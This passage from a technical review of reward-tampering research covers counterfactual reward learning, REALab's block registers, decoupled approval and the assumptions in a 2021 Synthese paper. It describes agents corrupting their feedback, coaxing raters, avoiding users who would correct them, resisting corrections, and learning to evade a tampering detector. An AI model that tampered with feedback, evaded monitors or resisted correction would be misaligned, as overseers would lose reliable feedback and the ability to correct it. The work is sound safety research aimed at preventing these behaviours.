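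The agent may also disregard corrections that people really make, if they would not have made them under π_safe. These corrections are the safeguard that motivates online training. In the earlier example, the reward function gave 1 point per step for a useless behaviour, and the user corrected this flaw after seeing the agent exploit it. Under a safe policy the agent never shows the behaviour, so the user never objects to it, and the counterfactual reward function keeps the flaw. The agent can then exploit it for ten steps and score 10 points without disabling the feedback button. A direct learner with a reasonable likelihood would treat the same correction as evidence about Θ* and stop. The designer can make the counterfactual agent learn from such corrections only by choosing a safe policy that brings them about, for example by showing the user descriptions of possible behaviours.

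The idea goes back to *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which uses "indifference" for a class of methods with three possible goals. The first is to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. The second is to have an agent behave as if a particular event could never happen. The third is to move an agent from one reward function to another as if the change came as a surprise to it. The counterfactual design pursues the first goal, with the user's feedback as the event.

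### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general definition that covers both designs and illustrates it with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change what the envelope says. An agent told to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own reward function and put it in. If the agent must instead maximize what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still put in its own message, but that message gives it no information about the one it is supposed to obey.

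Their formal model contains an environment μ, which the agent does not know, and a prior ξ over possible environments. A learning process ρ assigns a probability to every reward function R after each complete history h. The process is uninfluenceable, given ξ, if there is a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions on the basis of the environment alone, such that for all R and h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

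In words, the history counts only as evidence about which environment the agent is in, and the environment determines the reward function.

The model translates easily into the one that Everitt and colleagues use. They divide each observation into a state, which the reward function evaluates, and feedback data, from which the reward function is learned. The learning process ρ corresponds to their rule for deriving a reward function from feedback. The environment μ corresponds to their environment and the user's Θ* taken together, since the user's wishes are, to the agent, another unknown fact about the world. In direct learning, η reads off Θ*. In the counterfactual design, η computes the feedback that the environment would produce under π_safe.

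Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property. A process is unriggable if the *expected* reward function that the agent will end up with is the same under every policy, which is the conservation equation from direct learning applied to any learning process. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Whether the child's way of learning has these properties depends on the prior:

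| What the child believes about the parents' answers | Uninfluenceable? | Unriggable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

In the second case, choosing a parent does not make either career more likely, but it can still change which career the child ends up with, since the parents may disagree. In the third, the child learns nothing, because choosing a parent amounts to choosing a career. The same updating rule appears in all three rows, so an agent's rule can be uninfluenceable according to its own prior while, in the real world, whoever it happens to ask determines its objective. This is true of the direct learner that trusts the expert and the fool equally.

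A chess example shows why being unriggable is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent should be rewarded for winning with the colour it plays. Before the toss, it can swap the reward function for a white win with the one for a black win. Its chance of getting the reward function for a white win is one half whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

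Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process behaves like some uninfluenceable one. The equivalent process can be artificial. In one such process for the child with independent coin tosses, the correct objective is an even mixture of the two careers' reward functions when the parents disagree, and 1.5 times the banker's reward function minus 0.5 times the doctor's when both say "banker". These weights reproduce the expected result of every possible question, but nobody would choose them to describe what the parents want.

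A riggable process can make an agent act against every objective it might have. Suppose a banker's life is worth 10 and a doctor's 1, the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The agent asks the mother, for a total of 9, because asking the father would give it only 1. But asking the father is better under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions.

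### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues used Q-learning to train agents on a small grid version of this example, 1,000 times for each setting. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody gives both careers equal weight. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent's safe policy is to walk east to the mother, so its reward function is whatever she would say. The experiment treats her answer as correct.

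| Parents' answers | Standard agent's behaviour | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's behaviour and score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother, then follows her answer: 5.0 |
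| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | The same: 5.2 |

The standard agent goes wrong in three ways. In the first row, it asks a question whose answer is already certain, because only asking can change its reward function to the banker's. In the second, it avoids a question because the answer would make it lose half of the money's value. In the third, it asks the parent who is closer. Ordinary Q-learning produced all three behaviours once the agent's state included its current belief about its objective, so an agent can behave this way without reasoning about manipulation.

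The counterfactual agent's good results are weaker evidence, because the experiment defines the correct objective as the one that the safe policy would uncover. The agent therefore optimizes the same objective that the experiment uses to judge it. It would have kept listening to the mother even if the father had been the better adviser.

### The price of wanting information

Both designs leave the agent with an incentive to get more information, which can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues, in their 2021 revision, mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn what the user wants. The uninfluenceability result of Armstrong and colleagues does not rule this out either, because an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process can still have a reason to speed up its learning by undesirable means.

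In the two-object example, the expert's answer is worth 1 to a direct learner. If the expert does not want to talk, the agent will use force whenever it expects to lose less than 1 from the harm. If its candidate reward functions cover only rocks and diamonds, it expects no penalty for force. Suppose the designer adds the possibility that the user objects to force, with a penalty of 5. An agent that gives this a probability of 30 percent expects to lose 1.5 and leaves the expert alone, while one that gives it 10 percent expects to lose 0.5 and uses force. The protection therefore depends on the prior, as with the tidying robot. The time-inconsistency-ignoring agent has no incentive to force an answer.

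Both designs also need a lot of computation. A direct learner has to keep a probability for every candidate reward function and simulate how those probabilities will change along each possible future. With 20 kinds of object, each worth +1 or −1, there are more than a million candidates. The counterfactual agent also needs a second simulation for each plan. The small grid used by Armstrong and colleagues avoided the problem because its agent had only three possible beliefs and 12 locations, which made 36 states.

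Earlier work had shown how to turn the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game into a planning problem for a single agent. Each action in that problem includes a complete rule for what the person will do under each possible reward parameter, so the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 5 human actions and 10 parameters, there are 5¹⁰ rules, or almost 10 million. Malik and colleagues used the fact that the person, unlike the robot, has full information to reduce the complexity by an exponential factor without losing the optimal solution. Their method also relaxes the assumption that the person is rational. It made larger problems solvable, though still far smaller than those for which developers train reward functions on human feedback.

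A more basic restriction is that the designer must settle the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. They add that an instruction such as "ask a parent" requires definitions of asking and of parents that the agent cannot satisfy in some unintended way. They leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and easier to specify and modify.

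In 2019, Everitt and colleagues proposed combining the designs. An agent can learn directly about Θ* and ignore any future change to its own likelihood when it plans. It then has no reason to stop the user from replacing a likelihood that turns out to be wrong. The same arrangement works for the counterfactual agent's predictions. They also suggested running the ignoring, direct and counterfactual agents side by side and letting them vote on actions or veto each other's plans. The ignoring agent's veto could stop an interrogation only if that agent's current reward function already gave interrogation a low score.

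## 2020: Simulated agents with a reachable feedback channel

In an ordinary simulated environment, the software passes the reward straight to the learner and the agent cannot interfere with it, so the environment cannot show whether a trained agent will tamper. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform that removes this protection by sending all feedback through objects in the simulated world, which the agent can push, carry or throw.

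### Feedback stored in blocks

Objects called registers carry the feedback. The main kind consists of two blocks, a base and an offset, and the horizontal distance between them represents a number. To write a number, the simulator places the offset block at the right distance from the base block's original position. To read it, the simulator measures the current distance between the blocks. The next write corrects any push to the offset block, but pushing the base block makes every later reading wrong by the same amount. If the agent drags the base two units further from the offset block, a later reward of 0 reads as 2 and a reward of 1 reads as 3.

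A register is meant to represent the person who gives the feedback. A brief disturbance to it corresponds to one distorted rating, and a lasting disturbance corresponds to a change in the person's preferences. Kumar and colleagues argue that changing the function that computes feedback is no different from changing its output at every step, as long as the agent observes the same numbers. Unlike the 2019 paper, REALab therefore does not distinguish feedback tampering from reward-function tampering.

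The platform also separates two jobs that ordinary environments combine. The environment designer sets the task and its true reward function, which is used only to evaluate the agent. The agent designer chooses the learning algorithm, the kind of feedback and the position of the registers. A program called the feedback provider acts as the supervisor and writes its feedback to the registers. It may rely on a meter, such as a count of the agent's score, but the meter's reading also passes through a register, so the agent can corrupt both what the supervisor sees and what it reports.

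The mathematical counterpart extends the corrupt-reward process of 2017. At step t, the agent takes an action A_t and also submits a query K_t. The provider's true answer is δ(S_t, K_t), but the agent observes

c(S_{t+1}, K_t, δ(S_t, K_t)),

where c is the corruption function. Because c depends on the state *after* the action, the agent can corrupt the answer it is about to receive. An ordinary reinforcement learner always asks about the action it takes, so K_t = A_t.

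REALab measures tampering as the difference between the number the provider writes and the number the agent reads. This measure does not distinguish an agent that seeks out a register from one that bumps into it by accident. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each agent's corruption and performance with those of a baseline agent.

### Three ways of learning from the blocks

The main task, Unlock Door, takes place in a three-dimensional room. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first.

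Kumar and colleagues describe three agents on this task. One learns from the points it scores at each step. It ignores the apples, goes straight to the registers and carries them around, because moving a register changes the observed reward far more than an apple does. Another learns by imitating a demonstrator whose actions appear in the register, and it leaves the registers alone.

The third agent learns from advice about the long-term value of each action and picks the action with the highest observed value at that moment. It gathers apples until its route brings it next to a register, then picks the register up. It does not plan for later feedback, so it has no reason to travel to a register. But its present action can still influence the observed advice through the next state, and the agent tampers with the advice whenever one action is enough.

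### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to close this remaining path. The agents learn from approval, a score for how good the supervisor considers an action, including its long-term consequences. Because the score already accounts for those consequences, the agent optimizes only the immediate approval. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. Learning adjusts only the probability of k.

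The analysis assumes that corruption adds an amount to each answer that depends on the state but not on the question. If the agent's action leads to state s′, the observed approval is δ(s, k) + c_{s′}. In a small example from the paper with two actions, the supervisor gives the intended action an approval of 1 and the tampering action 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to any answer.

| Action carried out | Answer if the agent asks about the intended action | Answer if it asks about tampering |
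| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary approval learner gets feedback only on the action it takes. It receives 1 for the intended action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled learner receives all four answers. In each row, the intended action scores 1 more than tampering. If the policy takes each action half the time, the answers average 6 for the intended action and 5 for tampering.

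The general argument takes only a few lines. A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters in the direction of the observed approval times ∇ log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. The expected update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c_{s′}) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_{s′}] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into a product because s′ depends on a, and the agent drew k independently of a. Its second factor is always zero:

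Σ_k π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The remaining update is the one the agent would make if nobody could corrupt the feedback. When a and k are the same action, the corruption and the gradient vary together, so the term does not split. It then pushes the policy towards actions that lead to large corruptions.

This protection comes from the learning rule, not from the approval the agent observes. In the example, the average observed approval is 10 for a policy that always tampers and 1 for a policy that never does. A method that searched for the policy with the highest observed approval would therefore choose tampering, even if it drew its questions independently. Langlois and Everitt later found a similar dependence on the learning algorithm for agents whose actions are overridden.

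### A hidden route back to tampering

Independent sampling is not quite enough for Q-learning, because the policy changes during training and influences both what the agent does and what it requests feedback on.

Suppose the agent in the example tampers 90 percent of the time in the first half of training and 10 percent of the time in the second. The average corruption is 9 in the first phase and 1 in the second. Nine in ten of its questions about tampering come from the first phase, so their average answer is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Nine in ten of its questions about the intended action come from the second phase, so their average answer is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Tampering looks better overall, although the intended action scores 1 higher in each phase.

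The remedy is to weight each answer in inverse proportion to the probability of asking that question. Both phases then count equally for both actions, and the averages become 5 for tampering and 6 for the intended action. Uesato and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this correction ends up ranking actions as the supervisor does, under the same assumption about corruption. They also ran the two-action example 100 times per method. With the correction, the learned values favoured the intended action on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 runs. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none with ordinary approval Q-learning.

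The 2019 method of analysis could miss this failure. A single-step diagram has no arrow from the question to the corruption, so it would suggest that the agent cannot gain by changing what it asks. The learner still drifted towards tampering because its changing policy affected both the question and the corruption. A causal influence diagram takes the agent's objective as given, while Uesato and colleagues start from the algorithm and work out what it ends up optimizing.

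### Results

In the Unlock Door experiment, an episode counted as tampering if the written and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The benchmark agent learned from a secure reward signal outside the simulated world.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
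| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning, corrected | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The benchmark agent has nothing to gain from disturbing the registers, so its 6 percent is the rate of accidental tampering. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matches it. Most of the improvement over the standard agent comes from learning from approval one step at a time, which lowers the rate to 18 or 26 percent. Decoupling removes much or all of the remaining excess over 6 percent. Each figure averages two training runs. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agents, so the gap between 18 and 6 percent is probably real. Returns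 varied by up to 1 point, so the gap between 13.7 and 13.4 is little evidence of a difference in performance.

Training an agent against a tampering detector can teach it to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize tampering, and it caught every tampering episode by a standard agent not used in its training. They then used the network to penalize a new agent during training and to end any episode in which it put the probability of tampering above 50 percent. The new agent learned to move between the two blocks, shifting each a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

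Decoupling made no visible difference on a simpler task, Seek-Avoid, in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. All the approval agents tampered in 1 to 3 percent of episodes, compared with 68 percent for the standard agent. But the supervisor in that task had learned to disapprove of tampering, whereas the one in Unlock Door was indifferent to it. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random decision processes with 10 states and 4 actions, in which corruption was larger than the true rewards. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned more than 80 percent of its supervisor's return in all of them, while the ordinary one did so in 35 percent. These processes were built to satisfy the assumption about corruption, so the results mainly confirm the proof.

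Whether one-step approval is enough without decoupling depends on how many steps tampering takes. Farquhar and colleagues later tested their one-step method, without decoupling, in a grid where a camera ends the episode if it detects a box entering a hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed one box in front of the camera, then got both boxes into the hole. The one-step agent did not, because blocking the camera brings reward only in later steps. In Unlock Door, by contrast, an agent standing next to a register could corrupt its feedback with a single action.

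Farquhar and colleagues also tried a kind of approval that they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. After each action, a frozen model played out the rest of the episode, and the result became the approval. In a language model experiment, the agent soon learned to exploit the frozen model, so the reward hacking returned. Separating the agent from its own later actions does not help if the approval still depends on outcomes that the agent can steer.

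### When corruption favours particular answers

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises approval specifically for itself, which they call self-aggrandizing.

Suppose tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, questions about tampering get an average answer of 10p, while questions about the intended action always get 1. Tampering therefore gets the higher average answer when p exceeds 0.1. At p = 0.05, learning still makes tampering rarer on average, but at p = 0.2 it makes tampering more common, which further raises the average answer about tampering. Uesato and colleagues suggest that some guarantee may survive if such self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at each step, but they leave the proof to future work.

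Persuasion often has this form. The robot that promises its user a luxurious afterlife for choosing rocks raises the user's approval of rocks only. The fool in the 2019 grid also breaks the assumption. An unwanted object goes from −1 to +1 while a wanted one stays at +1, so the difference between them disappears. The experiments on decoupled approval therefore leave open the cases of feedback tampering that worried Everitt and Hutter most.

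A constant shift in the feedback is harmless only for learners that compare answers. When Uesato and colleagues had imitation learners receive demonstrations through registers, returns fell to about half for one method and a quarter for the other. Each register encoded the demonstrator's action as a whole number, so accidentally pushing a register changed which action it represented.

### What the experiments test

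REALab provides evidence from one environment about whether a particular learner will find a tampering path, which a causal influence diagram cannot show. The standard agent found the path and followed it, neglecting the task. The agents that maximized one step of feedback tampered mainly where one step was enough to do so.

The tampering rates depend on the design of the room. The agents can solve the tasks without touching a register, and when the registers were too far from the apples, the agents never discovered that they could tamper, so Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance. They expect tampering to be more likely in the real world, where a personal assistant cannot do its job without interacting with the person who rates it. They call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test" because a design that fails there should worry its developers, but one that passes may still fail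 elsewhere.

No people gave feedback in these experiments. The approval came from a neural network that had learned the task with secure access to the true rewards, and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term value of actions that the agent never carried out, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder than rating what happened. The blocks also only shift a number, so they cannot represent a person who comes to like one thing more and another less.

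The comparison included none of the main remedies of 2019. Current-reward-function optimization needs the agent to receive an entire reward function, but a two-block register carries a single number. Uesato and colleagues discussed the method but did not run it. They also left out direct learning and the counterfactual design, noting that methods which infer the true reward function need accurate estimates of uncertainty, which neural networks have difficulty producing.

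A later test covers part of this gap. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply current-reward-function optimization to standard deep reinforcement learning. Their seven environments include a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The agent first learns a reward model and a value function in a copy of the grid without the switch. Afterwards, whenever a new experience brings a reward that differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the method does the following:

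```
train one copy of the agent with the new experience and one without it
run both copies from the start of the episode
score both with the present reward model and value function
keep the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well
```

Across ten runs per environment, the ordinary learners exploited the flaws, while this method performed about as well as a learner trained on the intended reward. A simpler alternative was to freeze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent keep learning from it. This matched the learner trained on the intended reward in five of the seven environments, including rocks and diamonds, but failed badly in a grid where the frozen model had not captured the true reward accurately.

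Both versions need initial data free of tampering. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the method also scored the two copies using the environment's true dynamics rather than a learned model.

The test concerns changes to the reward function, but none of the seven environments includes a user who legitimately revises it. Like a time-inconsistency-considering agent, the method resists changes to its current values. If a user corrected a flaw that the reward model had learned, the copy trained on the correction would score worse under the old model, so the method would discard the correction. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated initial model can entrench bad preferences.

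## 2021: Feedback tampering reclassified and the assumptions stated

The journal version of the 2019 paper appeared in *Synthese* in 2021, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna joining Everitt and Hutter as authors. It reduces the three kinds of reward tampering to two by treating feedback tampering as a case of reward-function tampering, while RF-input tampering remains separate. It also numbers the assumptions behind each remedy. The assumptions matter more in practice than the new labels because several are doubtful when the reward function comes from human feedback.

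### Tampering as a broken condition

A user who installs or trains a reward function relies on certain conditions holding while the agent runs, which Everitt and colleagues call the intended-RF conditions. If they hold, the user hopes that the implemented reward function will match the intended one, either at once or eventually. The user may never have written these conditions down, but they typically include that the agent does not touch the function's source code or the feedback that trains it. The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

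The 2021 version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid has the two parameter tiles and a user, who sets both parameters to their intended values when the agent visits the user. The implemented reward function starts wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or visit a parameter tile.

Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, all three fit into the goal area, and only the final state counts.

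| Plan | Conditions the agent breaks | Observed reward | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visit the user, then bring in the diamond | None | 1 | 1 |
| Walk around the user, then bring in the rocks | Avoids the user | 2 | −2 |
| Walk around the user, step on the diamond tile, then bring in everything | Avoids the user and visits a parameter tile | 3 | −1 |
| Walk around the user, step on both tiles, then bring in the diamond | Avoids the user and visits parameter tiles | 1 | 1 |

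A standard agent prefers the plan worth 3. The agent that brings in only the rocks never changes its reward function, but it is also tampering, because it avoids the person who would have corrected that function. In the last row, the agent steps on both tiles and installs exactly the function the user wanted, yet the definition still counts this as tampering. That seems right, since the user's trust in the function depends on certain conditions, and here the function is correct by luck.

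The definition of feedback tampering depends on the conditions the user assumed. In the formal model, the modeller has to specify these conditions as a set of state-action pairs and decide to read two tiles as a reward function. Everitt and colleagues accept that nobody can tell from an ordinary Markov decision process whether an agent is tampering. Without the modeller's labels, the same grid is a puzzle in which some tiles change the value of rocks.

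For code, the condition is usually easy to state, for example that only the developer edits a given file. It is harder to state for feedback. Suppose a robot explains to its rater why it took a detour, and the rater gives it a better score. This is tampering if the user meant raters to judge unaided, but not if the user expected them to hear the robot's reasons. The definition can therefore settle such cases only after someone has worked out what good feedback requires.

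### One category or two

The argument for merging is the paper's own. Everitt and colleagues describe every change to the implemented reward function with a single update rule,

P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, Θ*, S_t, A_t).

This rule covers both the user's corrections and the agent's influence, whether the agent edits the parameters itself or flatters a rater whose answers train them. In either case, a standard agent can gain through the path A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2. The 2019 analysis had treated the reward function as external to the agent when discussing code, but the reward model as part of the agent when discussing feedback. Treating Θ_t as an environment variable throughout allows one diagram to cover both.

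The old boundary was thin, as an example from the earlier papers shows. The 2018 catalogue describes an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update, to illustrate what can go wrong with a reward function fixed in advance. In 2021 the same agent illustrates feedback tampering. The example fits both categories because an update from the manufacturer is new code and also a correction by a person.

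None of these papers argues for keeping two categories after the merger, but the best reason to keep them can be inferred from Everitt and Hutter's 2019 discussion of agents that protect their reward function. They saw advantages in both kinds of current-reward-function agent when the agent could change the code, but called the choice between them much easier for feedback, where an agent that considers time-inconsistency resists correction.

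The merged category does not show this difference. In the 2021 grid, the considering agent avoids the user and leaves the parameter tiles alone. It therefore breaks a condition and tampers, although it is one of the two variants the paper offers as solutions to tampering. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between them depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. They had already answered that question in the 2019 version for a reward function that is still being learned from people.

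Another reason, also inferred, is that feedback carries information about Θ* and overwritten code does not. The 2021 paper's diagram for direct learning reflects this by dropping the implemented reward functions and bringing back the feedback data D_t. But this reason is weaker than it looks, because a reward function that the user has just corrected is also evidence about Θ*, and the counterfactual agent treats it that way. A change is informative because it came from the user, whether as a rating or as a line of code.

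In practice, a developer can isolate a finished reward function from the agent, at least for a time, but a person who judges the agent's work has to see that work and often talk to the agent. In 2020, Armstrong and colleagues still wrote of a "feedback tampering problem", which they traced to online learning. They argued that when an agent learns its reward function while maximizing it, the person's feedback becomes a target for optimization. They added that a small change to the environment can make a learning process manipulable. The papers do not explicitly contrast isolating a reward function with isolating a person, but the contrast follows from what they say about each.

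The merged category describes equally well what a standard agent may have an incentive to do, but it is less useful to a designer choosing a remedy, who still has to ask whether the next change to the reward function is more likely to come from a fault or from the user.

### Three missing arrows

The 2021 paper's claims about current-reward-function agents hold only if certain arrows are absent from the diagram. Each absence rules out a particular way for the agent at step 1 to gain from changing Θ_2. Everitt and colleagues say these assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling and may not fully hold in many contexts.

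The implemented reward function must be *private*, meaning that it does not directly affect the state of the world. If we restore the arrow Θ_2 → S_3, the agent has the path

A_1 → Θ_2 → S_3 → R^1_3,

where R^1_3 is the value of the state S_3 according to the reward function of step 1. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Suppose a delivery robot can make 10 deliveries alone. Another firm will lend it a truck, but only if its reward function also values that firm's parcels. With the truck it could make 16 deliveries, but under the changed function it would give half of them to the other firm, which leaves 8 of its own.

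The considering agent foresees this, compares 8 with 10, and keeps its function. The ignoring agent plans as if it will keep serving its current function after the change, so it compares 16 with 10, changes the function, and ends up with 8. So when privacy fails, ignoring future changes can make tampering more attractive.

The reward function must also be *state-based*, meaning that when Θ_1 scores a later state, the score may depend on that state but not on which reward function is in force by then. Without this assumption, the diagram has an arrow from Θ_2 to the reward, which gives the path A_1 → Θ_2 → R^1_2.

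A developer could easily create this path while trying to prevent tampering. Suppose the reward function subtracts 1 point for every step on which the parameters differ from their starting values. If the user corrects them with nine steps left, the agent will lose 9 points, so even the ignoring agent will take any detour around the user that loses fewer points. A penalty for standing on a parameter tile does not have this effect, because it depends only on where the agent is.

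The last assumption is that reward functions are *uninformative* about how the world works. It fails if something hidden, such as an unknown feature Θ^T of the environment, influences both the reward function and later states. The connection is

Θ_2 ← Θ^T → S_3 → R^1_3,

and the agent can use it by looking at Θ_2 before choosing A_2. It may then change its reward function because the user's reaction reveals something useful.

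For instance, a robot working at night needs a part from a locked storeroom and does not know whether anyone is on duty to open it. To find out, it flips a reward parameter that doesn't affect tonight's errand. If somebody restores the parameter within a minute, the robot goes to the storeroom. Otherwise, it drives to a depot further away. An ignoring agent does not do this, because it plans as if its later selves will not see the later reward functions, so it doesn't need the assumption.

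Uninformativeness also requires that there be no arrow from the user's wishes Θ* to the state. This requirement is doubtful wherever people have already arranged things the way they like. Everitt and colleagues themselves point to 2019 work by Shah and colleagues that used states to infer the intended reward function.

### The same assumptions for feedback

For direct learning, which scores states by the intended reward function, the three assumptions apply to the feedback data instead, because a direct learner cannot tamper with Θ* but might influence the data.

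If the data are not private, the arrow D_2 → S_3 gives the path

A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → S_3 → R_3.

A repair robot might work for an employer who assigns houses according to customer ratings. Honest ratings bring it 40 houses a month, and ratings coaxed from customers bring 60. The robot has a perfect likelihood, so it knows that coaxed ratings tell it nothing about what customers want. It still gains from them, because they let it do 20 more repairs a month that customers want. Unless the intended reward function counts coaxing as bad, the robot will coax. Using ratings for a second purpose, such as deciding which system to deploy more widely, can break the assumption in this way.

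If the intended reward function depends on the data, the arrow D_2 → R_2 restores a direct path from feedback to reward:

A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → R_2.

Suppose a hotel wants its booking assistant to raise the guest satisfaction score, and also uses that score to teach the assistant what guests like. The assistant learns that the hotel wants a high score and starts asking for scores just after handing out free drinks. Its belief about Θ* is correct, but it has the same reason as a standard agent to inflate the feedback.

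Armstrong's definition of an uninfluenceable process does not exclude this case by itself. In *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms*, he compared his model with that of Everitt and Hutter. His reward functions score a whole history, including any feedback the agent has observed, while theirs score only the states. An agent in Armstrong's model can therefore learn its objective from an uninfluenceable process and still have an objective that rewards pleasing feedback. Scoring only the states removes that possibility.

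The data must also be uninformative about how the environment works. If we restore the arrow Θ^T → D_2, the path A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3 is the same as before, but the learner can now use the feedback to learn about the environment as well as the user's aims. For example, a robot in a chemical plant that does not know whether opening a valve is safe could announce that it is about to open it and watch whether the engineer objects. From an objection, the robot would learn about the plant, and perhaps nothing new about the engineer's aims.

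This assumption must fail often, since people judge plans partly by what they know. A rater may reject a bridge design because she can see that the bridge will collapse. The consequence is milder than in the other two cases. The agent still has an incentive to seek informative feedback, but we can no longer say that the feedback is useful to it only for learning what the user wants.

The table shows which assumptions each claim needs.

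| Agent | What Everitt and colleagues claim | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | It may want to tamper with its reward function | None of the three |
| Considers time-inconsistency | It can want to influence the reward function only to preserve it | Private, state-based and uninformative reward function |
| Ignores time-inconsistency | It does not want to influence the reward function | Private and state-based reward function |
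| Direct learner | It can want to influence the feedback only to learn more about Θ* | Private, state-based and uninformative, in the feedback versions |
| Counterfactual | It can want to influence the reward function only to learn what that function would have been under the safe policy | Private, state-based and uninformative reward function |

The ignoring agent gets the strongest conclusion from the fewest assumptions, since both learning designs keep a motive to gather information.

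The paper is less careful when it introduces the two learning designs together, describing an uninfluenceable process as one whose *expected* output is the same whatever the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues call this weaker property unriggable. The loose wording does not affect the claims in the table, because the diagrams do give the stronger property: no arrow runs from the agent's actions into Θ* or into the counterfactual copy.

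A few assumptions apply to every row. An implemented reward function must exist at each step, so the model cannot represent an agent that breaks the function and leaves it with no output. The analysis covers agents that learn while deployed in the environment that computes their reward. Everitt and colleagues expect many of the results to carry over to agents trained in one place and deployed in another, but they leave the details to further work. They also consider only the objective that training sets, so the diagrams do not represent the possibility that a trained model may pursue some other goal.

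### Combining learning with indifference

Everitt and colleagues return to their suggestion of an agent that learns about its objective and is indifferent to changes in how it learns. Learning and indifference are compatible because learning about Θ* changes how the agent values outcomes, while ignoring time-inconsistency changes what it predicts about its own later choices. The designer applies this second change only to the learning process, so the agent still foresees how new feedback will change its beliefs.

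Write L_t for the learning process installed at step t. In direct learning, L_t is the prior and the likelihood. In the counterfactual design, it is the reward model together with the method for predicting what would have happened under the safe policy. The combined agent then works like this:

```
read the learning process L_t and all feedback so far
for each possible policy π:
    simulate the remaining states and feedback under π
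    use L_t to work out which objective each simulated history supports
    score the simulated states by that objective
take the action that the highest-scoring policy chooses
at step t+1, read L_{t+1}, which the user may have replaced
```

This extends current-reward-function optimization by one level. The agent holds fixed the process that produces the reward function, but the reward function can change as feedback arrives.

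The two-object example shows why holding the process fixed is not enough. Suppose the designer has reversed the likelihood, so that the agent trusts the fool and thinks the expert's answers are worthless. Before asking anyone, the agent can either pass or avoid a terminal where the user would install the correct likelihood.

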